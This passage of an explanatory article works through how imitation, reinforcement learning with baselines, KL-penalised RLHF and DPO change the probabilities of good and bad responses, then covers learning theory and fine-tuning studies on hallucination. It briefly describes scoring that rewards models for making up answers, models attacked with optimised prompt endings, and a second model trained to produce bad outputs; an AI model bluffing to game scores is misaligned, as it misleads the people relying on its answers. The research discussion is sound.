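The baseline $b$ is usually an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. Some algorithms compute it from the other responses sampled for the same prompt, while PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to estimate it. Each response is weighted by $r(y) - b$, so a response that scores below the baseline gets a negative weight, and the update lowers its probability where SFT would raise it. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call this a "negative gradient" and treat it as a main difference between reinforcement learning and imitation.

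The earlier example had four responses with separate logits: a correct answer A, a valid paraphrase B, a confident error C, and an "I don't know" D. Suppose a reward model scores them 1, 1, −1 and 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.3 gives weights of 0.7, 0.7, −1.3 and −0.3. When the model writes A, the update is the earlier imitation step multiplied by 0.7, so it still lowers B's logit. When the model writes C, the update lowers C's logit by 0.91 and raises the other three.

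Averaging over what the model might write, in proportion to the probabilities, gives the exact gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_v} = p_v\, (r_v - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward. One step of size 1 has these effects:

| Response | Reward | Weight | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | +0.7 | +0.28 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
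| B, valid paraphrase | 1 | +0.7 | +0.14 | 0.200 | 0.217 |
| C, confident error | −1 | −1.3 | −0.39 | 0.300 | 0.192 |
| D, "I don't know" | 0 | −0.3 | −0.03 | 0.100 | 0.092 |

The paraphrase gains probability this time. D loses a little, even though its reward is neutral, because the average reward is higher. In reinforcement learning, a "bad" response is one that is worse than what the model currently tends to write. The step raises the average reward to 0.52, so a response with a reward of 0.4 would have had a positive weight before the step but would have a negative one after it.

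A response can lose probability even if its weight is positive. Suppose a developer added 10 to every reward and left out the baseline. Every response the model wrote would then get a positive weight, with 11 for A and 9 for C, the error. The average gradient would not change. C would still lose probability because training would push the better responses up harder.

A more realistic version has a reward of 1 for A and B, 0 for C and D, and no baseline. Every update then imitates one of the model's own correct answers or does nothing, yet the average change in C's logit is −0.18, the same as with a baseline. So reinforcement learning can make bad outputs less likely without negative weights, but it needs rewards that differ between responses and responses that come from the current model.

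This equivalence holds on average for a single step on fresh samples. A real update uses a limited number of samples, and without a baseline the estimates are much noisier. If a small batch contains C and not A, a weight of 9 on C makes the error more likely. The equivalence also fails when a developer makes several updates from the same batch or trains on a fixed collection of good responses. In those cases negative weights may have an effect that positive ones can't, but that has to be tested by experiment.

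### What remains under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty included, the RLHF objective for a prompt is

$$\sum_y p(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. This KL divergence averages over the model's own responses, while the one in imitation averages over the demonstrators'.

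Finding the best possible $p$ takes only a little algebra. Putting both sums under one logarithm gives

$$-\beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all responses. Dividing by $Z$ turns the expression under the fraction line into a set of probabilities, $p^*$, and the objective becomes $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z$. The last term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is smallest when $p$ equals $p^*$. The optimum is therefore

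$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the ideal RLHF model, each response's probability is its probability before RLHF times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The odds of a bad response against a good one are therefore the old odds times $e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the good response's reward minus the bad one's.

If a good and a bad response start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 2 and $\beta = 0.5$, the bad response ends up with odds of $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018. That is about one bad response for every 55 good ones. The odds never reach zero because an exponential is always positive. Once a response is very rare, making it rarer adds more to the penalty than to the reward.

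The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the odds would be 0.135, the same as the odds that a labeller prefers the bad response when the reward gap is 2. At $\beta = 0.1$ they would be about two in a billion, but little would then keep the model to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal probabilities for the four responses are 0.646 for A, 0.323 for its paraphrase B, 0.009 for the error and 0.022 for "I don't know". A and B keep their original ratio of two to one because their rewards are equal. Training endlessly to imitate A would instead drive the probabilities of both the paraphrase and the error to zero.

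Under this formula, if the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful response the same score as a good one, their relative odds at the optimum are the same as after SFT. Even if the model correctly scores the harmful response lower, the gap must be large enough to make that response rare. Reducing its odds from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million at $\beta = 0.5$ requires a gap of 4.6, which corresponds to 99 percent of labellers preferring the alternative.

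### Training on comparisons directly

DPO uses the same optimum in the other direction. Instead of starting from a reward and finding the best model, Rafailov and colleagues start from a model and ask which reward would make it the best one. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The awkward quantity here is $Z$, a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z$ cancels. Replacing $p^*$ with the model in training leads to a loss that contains no separate reward model:

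$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} \right)$$

Write $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta \log \left( p(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y) \right)$, the reward implied by how far the model has moved from the reference. Differentiating the loss, and reversing the sign because training goes downhill, gives the direction of the update:

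$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big) \big[ \nabla \log p(y^+) - \nabla \log p(y^-) \big]$$

The bracket is the SFT update for the chosen response minus the SFT update for the rejected one. The factor in front is a half at the start, when the model equals the reference, and shrinks as the model learns to rank the two responses correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor could make a model degenerate.

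In the four-response example, suppose a labeller prefers A to C. Imitating A changes the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.6, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1. Reversing an imitation step on C changes them by +0.4, +0.2, −0.7 and +0.1. Together, the two steps raise A's logit by 1, lower C's by 1, and leave those of B and D, which the labeller did not judge, unchanged.

With $\beta = 1$ and a step of size 1, the factor of a half gives changes of +0.5 and −0.5, and the new probabilities are 0.578, 0.175, 0.159 and 0.088. The paraphrase and "I don't know" each lose about an eighth of their probability, only because A's gain is larger than C's loss and the probabilities must sum to one.

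The exact cancellation depends on each response having its own logit. In real models, DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this "likelihood displacement".

### What happens to the paraphrase

The table compares one step of each method. The last row gives the odds of the paraphrase against the error, which show whether a method separates the two.

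| | Start | Imitating A | Reinforcement learning | Preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.400 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.578 |
| B, valid paraphrase | 0.200 | 0.136 | 0.217 | 0.175 |
| C, confident error | 0.300 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
| D, "I don't know" | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Odds of B against C | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

Imitation lowers the probability of the error slightly more than reinforcement learning does. This difference means little because the step sizes are arbitrary, but it shows that a bad output can become less likely without any negative signal in training. The odds between the paraphrase and the error are more informative, because they barely change under imitation, while under the other two methods the paraphrase becomes more likely than the error.

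The demonstration contained no information about B, so the imitation loss treated B like any other output that was not A. The comparison contained none either. DPO did not change B's logit, which ended up above C's only because C's fell. Reinforcement learning could raise B's logit because it had a score for B, equal to A's.

Part of this result comes from the data rather than the algorithm, since reinforcement learning received four scores and imitation received one good answer. The result also depends on how accurate the scores are. If the reward model had wrongly given the paraphrase −1, the same step would have taken the odds to 0.73, about where imitation left them.

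Comparisons can also penalize good responses, because a rejected response may still be acceptable. If the labeller had compared A with B and preferred A, the DPO step would have lowered B's logit by 0.5 and left C's unchanged. The odds would have dropped to 0.40, which is worse than with imitation or no training.

Ranking all four responses undoes most of the damage. If the labeller ranks them A, B, D, C from best to worst, the ranking yields six comparisons, of which B wins two and loses one. A DPO step on the average of the six raises B's logit slightly and brings the odds to 0.93. Comparisons are therefore useful when they cover a range of responses, including bad ones, while training on a single pair may do the opposite of what a developer wants.

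### Outputs too rare to sample

The gradient formula for reinforcement learning, like the one for imitation, has a factor of $p_v$. A response that the model almost never writes therefore gets almost no push on average, however low its reward. With sampling, it usually gets no push at all.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) state in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard reinforcement learning directly reduces the probability of a bad output only if the model writes it during training. Otherwise, its probability can fall only indirectly, because other responses become more likely or because the effect of penalising something similar carries over.

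InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage had about 31,000 prompts. Suppose the model wrote one response to each, and each response had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a certain kind of harmful output. There is a 73 percent chance that the output would never appear. The model would have to write about 300,000 responses to have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. Users of a popular assistant can easily send a billion queries, which would produce around 10,000 of these outputs at the same rate.

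The problem gets worse as training succeeds. For example, a model might have only two possible responses, one good and one bad, with rewards that differ by 2. With exact gradient steps of size 1, halving the bad response's probability takes about 25 steps if it starts at 1 percent, but about 25,000 if it starts at 1 in 100,000.

DPO doesn't have this weakness. At the start of training, a comparison lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.00001. But the dataset has to include the rare response, and developers usually build these datasets from samples of the model too. Zhao and colleagues point out that DPO may fail to generalise to bad outputs missing from the data.

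The direct negative signal in RLHF acts mainly on the mistakes a model makes often, but RLHF can also affect rare harms. A model that has been penalised for many insults probably becomes less likely to produce one that never came up in training. The size of this effect depends on what the outputs have in common inside the model, and it can't be worked out from the gradient on the logits.

### Training a second model to find bad outputs

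Zhao and colleagues proposed a method called RePULSe for reaching the rare ones. It trains a second language model, alongside the main one, to write responses that score badly and that the main model might plausibly write itself. The second model aims at the distribution

$$s(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\lambda r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly low rewards count. This has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with the sign of the reward reversed and the current model as the reference. In the four-response example with $\lambda = 1$, the confident error is 30 percent of the main model's output but 72 percent of the target. A response with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would make up about 18 percent of the target if its reward were 10 below everything else's.

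In each training step, the main model writes responses and receives an ordinary policy-gradient update. The second model also writes responses, and the program lowers the main model's probability of producing these, using the SFT gradient with a minus sign. Since the second model only approximates the target, the program weights its samples to correct for the difference. Zhao and colleagues train the second model with the forward KL divergence, the same one that imitation minimises, because it penalises leaving out any kind of output and the second model is meant to find as many kinds of failure as possible.

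The first test of RePULSe used a problem small enough for exact calculation. DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a handpicked list, mostly of swear words. Two standard algorithms, PPO and the simpler REINFORCE, quickly reduced the total probability of bad outputs and then made little further progress. With RePULSe, that probability kept falling and ended much lower, at nearly the same average reward. We would expect this pattern from the sampling argument.

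Two larger tests used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, separate reward models, and 20,000 training prompts, some written to provoke bad behaviour. Responses were limited to 20 tokens in one test and 100 in the other. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so it made half as many updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs, although with the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already fairly rare. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically optimised prompt endings, but that test covered only ten prompts.

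In these larger tests, "bad" meant a score below a threshold on the same reward model that guided the training. Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading examples, and most responses below them were egregious. But if the reward model mistakenly gave a bad output a high score, the training would not discourage that output and the evaluation would not count it as bad. The evaluation of the 1-billion-parameter model also used only 10,000 responses per training run, far too few to measure failures as rare as one in a million.

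The advantage also depended on training the main model nearly to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where more updates would still have helped, RePULSe made two passes over the prompts and fell well behind standard methods that made four. Nobody knows yet whether the approach works for much larger models. A well-trained model that rarely misbehaves may give the second model little to learn from. A capable second model would also be dangerous if someone stole or released it, because its training rewards the outputs the main model is supposed to avoid.

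## What can be learned from correct answers alone

Goldberg's case for negative feedback comes from learning theory, which studies what any algorithm could learn from a given kind of data, whatever loss it uses. His first argument is that a teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out examples, unless the learner can ask questions. His second is that imitation teaches a model to make things up, because some of the answers it imitates contain facts it hasn't learned. Theorems apply to the first argument, but they support it less than one might expect. Only experiments can settle the second.

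### A teacher who withholds examples

Suppose a learner has to work out a rule from examples that satisfy it, and a teacher picks the examples. Goldberg points out that a hostile or careless teacher can lead the learner to a wrong rule by withholding the examples that would show it is wrong. The teacher can't do this if the learner can ask whether its own guesses are right, because Goldberg assumes that the teacher always answers truthfully.

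The theory of what can be learned from correct examples alone goes back to E. Mark Gold's paper "Language Identification in the Limit" (1967). Gold treated a language as a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, receives strings from one of them, and guesses which one after each string. It succeeds if its guess is always right from some point on, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point.

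Gold's abstract distinguishes two ways of presenting a language. A "text" lists the strings of the language in any order, each at least once. An "informant" lists all strings and labels each as belonging to the language or not. Demonstrations are closer to a text, and verdicts on a model's responses are closer to an informant.

A learner can identify some families of languages from an informant but not from a text. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that a text is not always enough, using sequences of whole numbers in place of strings. In a simplified version of the proof, the candidates are "all whole numbers", including the negative ones, and, for every whole number $n$, "all whole numbers from $n$ upwards".

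The teacher starts with 0, 1, 2, 3. The learner must eventually guess "from 0 upwards", because the teacher might go on like this forever, and then that guess would be right. After that guess, the teacher shows −1 and continues with 4, 5, 6 until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards". The teacher then shows −2, and so on. Continuing forever, the teacher shows every whole number, so the right answer is "all whole numbers", and the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

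A learner that always guesses "all whole numbers" is wrong whenever the true language has a lowest number, and no example from that language contradicts its guess. An informant solves this problem by also identifying numbers outside the language. The learner can guess "all whole numbers" until the informant identifies such a number, and from then on guess that the language starts at the smallest number it knows to be inside.

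Correct examples can't refute a guess that is too broad. A language model that produces all the good responses and some bad ones is the equivalent of such a guess.

If there are only a few candidates, the learner can eventually find the right one from correct examples alone. For example, if the candidates are "all whole numbers" and "even numbers", it can guess "even numbers" until an odd number appears, then switch to "all whole numbers". But the teacher can delay the first odd number for as long as it chooses, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess.

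### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan then changed the task from naming the language to just producing a string that belongs to it and that the teacher hasn't shown yet. The learner is never told whether its outputs are right.

In the example above, the learner can safely produce 4 once the teacher has shown 3, because every candidate that contains 3 also contains 4. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of arithmetic progressions. A learner that has been shown 7 and 10 can safely produce 13 and 16, although those two numbers don't determine where the progression starts or whether its step is 3 or 1.

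Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages. The remaining candidates may have no unseen string in common, so the algorithm needs a subtler rule. At step $t$ it takes the first $t$ candidates on the list and drops those that the examples contradict. They call a surviving candidate critical if it lies inside every surviving candidate earlier on the list. The algorithm then produces an unseen string from the last critical candidate.

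Each critical candidate is contained in the one before. The examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the true language, so the true language becomes critical and stays critical. From then on, the last critical candidate is either the true language or a subset of it, so every output is correct, though the algorithm never detects that it has reached this point.

In this setting, correct examples alone are enough for a learner to stop producing bad outputs. Gold's learner may be stuck with a wrong rule, but that doesn't mean it has to produce errors. However, the algorithm may lose breadth, drawing its outputs from an ever smaller share of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

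In the earlier four-response example, always imitating one correct answer had the same drawback. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, so the algorithm can also continue a user's text. But a valid continuation isn't necessarily useful. For example, the algorithm could answer most questions with "I don't know", which would be valid but unhelpful.

### Detecting a model's errors

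A developer may also want to know whether a finished model makes false statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. After each true statement, the detector has to decide whether the model ever produces a false one. The paper proves that a detector can succeed for a list of candidate languages exactly when a learner can identify the languages on that list, so detection is as hard as Gold's problem.

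For example, suppose the model produces every whole number, negative ones included. It makes no errors if the true language is all whole numbers, but every negative number is an error if the language starts at 0. The teacher shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports errors, then shows −1 and continues upwards until the detector reports errors again, then does the same with −2 and so on. Over the whole infinite sequence every number appears, so the true language is all whole numbers and the detector's infinitely many error reports were all false.

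If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, the task becomes almost trivial. The detector reports errors once it finds that the model would produce a statement labelled false, and reports none before then. Since the labels eventually cover every possible statement, this method works for every countable list of languages.

Karbasi and colleagues present the result as theoretical support for RLHF. It applies most directly to the reward model. But the comparisons used to train a reward model are weaker than the labels in the theorem, because both responses in a pair may be true, or both false. The theorem also relies on labels for everything the model could write, while a reward model has to extrapolate from a tiny fraction of those outputs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether noisy labels would be enough.

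### How the theorems differ from training

Researchers have long disagreed about how to apply Gold's theorem. Some cognitive scientists have used it to argue that if children receive no information about which sentences are wrong, something innate must stop them from settling on a language that is too broad. Johnson (2004) examines this argument and notes that views differ about exactly what the theorem shows. Applying the theorem to language models calls for similar caution, for several reasons.

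These theorems assume that an adversary chooses the examples, which isn't true of the web. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also hold for randomly drawn data, presumably because nothing limits how rare a missing string may be. With such a limit, a string's absence would be evidence that it isn't allowed. For example, if negative numbers were allowed and made up at least 1% of examples, the chance of seeing none in the first thousand would be at most about 1 in 23,000, so a learner who sees none can reasonably conclude that they aren't allowed.

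Gold's game also has no penalty for a guess that is too broad. The imitation loss does penalise excess breadth, but the penalty is small and does not depend on how harmful the extra outputs are, as the nerve agent example showed.

Text can also contain negative information, since a true sentence such as "Lyon is not the capital of France" denies a false one. If every false statement were denied somewhere in the data, a list of true statements would be as useful as an informant's labeled examples, and a detector could identify each falsehood once its denial appeared. The theorem on detection therefore depends on most false statements never being denied in the data. That seems right for obscure facts, since sources that give a person's birthday don't list the other 364 dates as wrong.

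Other simplifications make the theoretical task easier than the real one. Karbasi and colleagues assume that the examples contain no errors, that every statement is either true or false, and that the detector has unlimited computing power and time. A negative result under such favorable conditions is strong. A positive result such as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's means less in practice, because it sets no general limit on how many examples the algorithm needs. They prove that a fixed number is enough only when the list of candidates is finite.

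### Demonstrations of unknown facts

Goldberg takes his argument about invented facts from a 2023 lecture at Berkeley by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Berkeley's announcement gives the title as "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges". A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The Decoder, reporting on Schulman's talk "RL and Truthfulness - Towards TruthGPT", describes one of his types of hallucination as "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its own uncertainty.

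Suppose a labeller writes a factual question and its correct answer. If the base model can already produce that answer, SFT strengthens the link between the question and something the model has stored. If it can't, SFT still raises the probability of the answer. The model may memorise the pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful. Or it may learn a general habit of giving specific answers without having the facts.

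Checking the demonstrations more carefully doesn't help, because they are already correct. Whether a demonstration does harm depends on what the particular model knows, which the labeller can't see. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and most of the answers it makes up score badly. Goldberg expects that the model will eventually learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain.

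He applied the same reasoning to the practice, popular in 2023, of training open base models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. The open model lacks some facts that the GPT model has, so imitation would teach it to make up facts. It may also have facts that the GPT model lacks, in which case imitation would teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

Goldberg writes that this argument "provably holds", but he gives no proof, and it depends on whether a model memorises or generalises.

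### Why base models invent facts

Language models can make up facts even before SFT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pre-training would produce such errors even if the training text were free of mistakes.

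Their proof compares writing with judging. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors, and imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. One counts it as judging a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

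$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid" test, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives them.

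There are 365 possible statements of a person's birthday, one valid and 364 false. If the birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model without further information gives each statement a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so every statement is classified as an error. This is wrong only for the valid statement, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No statement exceeds the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7 percent. The true rate is 364/365, which rounds to the same figure.

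A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula because, if the training text contains dates but never "I don't know", $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. But the model would have an enormous cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so pre-training tends to bring $\delta$ close to zero. A model with such a small $\delta$ has to guess where it lacks the facts.

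For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate can be estimated from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20 percent, the model should get at least about 20 percent of the facts wrong. The reasoning comes from a method by Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the total probability of items not seen at all. The full theorem subtracts further terms from this rate, which lower the bound by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and about 2 with a hundred million. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this rate.

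The result generalises earlier work by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier framework counts anything the source of the documents could contain as a fact, whether or not it is true. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by separating valid statements from errors directly.

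Some errors occur because a model is too simple, whatever data it is trained on. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't use "She" to choose "her mind" over "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that any trigram model is wrong at least half the time on this sentence and its counterpart with "He".

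This does not mean that missing negative examples cause invented facts. A person who learns that Kalai was not born on 3 July still has 364 dates to choose from, and no number of corrections would let a trigram model use more than the two preceding words. Negative feedback can, however, train a model to abstain rather than guess. Kalai and colleagues accordingly hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

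### Experiments with unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of unknown facts in SFT. They trace the conjecture to Schulman, Goldberg and a 2021 post by Leo Gao, "Behavior cloning is miscalibrated". They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

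To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question 170 times, using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36 percent of the questions. They then built training sets of the same size from different kinds of fact, all with correct answers, and trained a model on each set for 50 passes.

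The model learned known facts quickly and unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing those facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but they lowered it with further training, as the table shows. A fact is "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it was right with only some.

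| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy at best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After training on unknown facts, the model failed on 44 percent of the questions it had previously got right every time. In a linear fit across all the training runs, learning a training set of only known facts raised test accuracy by 7.3 points, while learning one of only unknown facts lowered it by 8.3. A similar but smaller effect appeared on types of question absent from the training set, so learning where obscure places are could worsen answers about company founders. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving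 ungrounded answers.

Gekhman and colleagues didn't quite measure what Schulman described. He predicted that a model would invent answers where it had no knowledge, but they found that their model got questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, which forgetting could explain just as well. They also tested only one model, on short answers.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between the explanations. They reproduced the effect in three models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts held out from training peaked at 93 percent and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained no unknown facts.

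Kaplan and colleagues then trained models on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They reasoned that if SFT does harm by teaching a habit of answering without knowledge, training on the two kinds of place should do equal harm, because the model knows nothing about either.

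With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the drop grew with the realism of the names across four kinds, from 2.1 points for the codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names in similar ways. Their formula for the size of this push includes the overlap between the two representations, much like the overlap factor in the earlier account of how imitating a good answer can raise the probability of a bad one.

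This is good evidence that the loss of known facts is mostly forgetting, but weaker evidence against Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model could answer the question before training, so they don't measure invention on unknown questions. A habit of inventing might also be limited to questions like those that taught it. A model could learn to make up countries for names that look like codes but not for real cities, and the effect would then also grow with resemblance to the training questions.

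There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to answer confidently when it doesn't know the answer. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its responses mimic the answers in its fine-tuning data to questions it didn't know. If those answers were confident, the model's responses should be too.

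The forgetting, at least, can be reduced without using bad responses. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a copy, and then continued training with a penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from the copy's. The loss of accuracy shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The method also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, where it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

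### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Kang's result suggests fixing the problem within SFT by changing the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced the answer to every question about an unknown fact with "I don't know". They report the share of test questions that the model answered and its accuracy on those, which together give the shares of all test questions that it got right, got wrong and did not answer.

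| Training answers for unknown facts | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Best | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the new labels removed three-fifths of the wrong answers and about a sixth of the right ones. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8 percent at both stopping points, so most of the damage from long training was gone. Gekhman and colleagues note that R-Tuning, an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues (2023) that trains models to decline unknown questions, also improved accuracy on the answered questions. They also report that Meta's developers applied the broader lesson to Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what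 the model had learned in pre-training.

These results contradict Goldberg's claim that a developer must use reinforcement learning for questions about facts. He thought it was hard to train a model to abstain through supervised learning because nobody knows which facts the model has learned. Gekhman and colleagues found out by testing the model with questions, which took more than 15 million model runs for the whole dataset.

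This experiment counts as imitation alone if the term refers only to the training loss, which is the ordinary SFT loss. But someone first had to sample the model's own answers and mark them right or wrong to decide which questions should have "I don't know" as the demonstration. The training set therefore reflects those verdicts, as it does in rejection sampling. Under Goldberg's broad definition of reinforcement learning, the experiment even supports his argument.

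A training example that only marks a question as too hard for the model carries less information than an explicit judgment of the model's answers, because it doesn't single out any wrong answer. It can also become out of date, because it describes the base model, and training changes what the model can answer. Reinforcement learning instead scores the current model's answers each time.

Reinforcement learning also has trouble teaching a model to abstain. Goldberg points out that if the model never writes "I don't know", the algorithm has no abstentions to reward. He suggests starting with SFT on some examples of abstention, then using reinforcement learning with rewards that are very high for correct answers, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for wrong answers.

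Giving a wrong answer the same reward as "I don't know" teaches a model to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore rewards making up answers, even if the training marks wrong answers as wrong.

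They propose that each test should state a confidence threshold $t$ in its instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $c$ of being right then earns

$$c - (1 - c)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

points on average, which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80 percent sure loses a point on average by answering, and one that is 95 percent sure gains half a point.

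Gekhman and colleagues' two models, each taken at its best stopping point, rank differently depending on how they are scored. The model that always answers has higher accuracy, at 43% against 36%. If each wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, the model that always answers scores −14 and the model that sometimes abstains scores +14.

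## Measured probabilities of bad responses during training

Counting a model's wrong answers, as Gekhman's team did, shows what the model tends to write after training, but not how training changed the probability of a particular response. It also misses responses too rare to appear in a sample. Researchers can measure this probability more directly by feeding the model a fixed response one token at a time and adding up the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the tokens. They can repeat this throughout training, even for responses the model never trains on. A rise of 1 in this log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

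### The ORPO pilot

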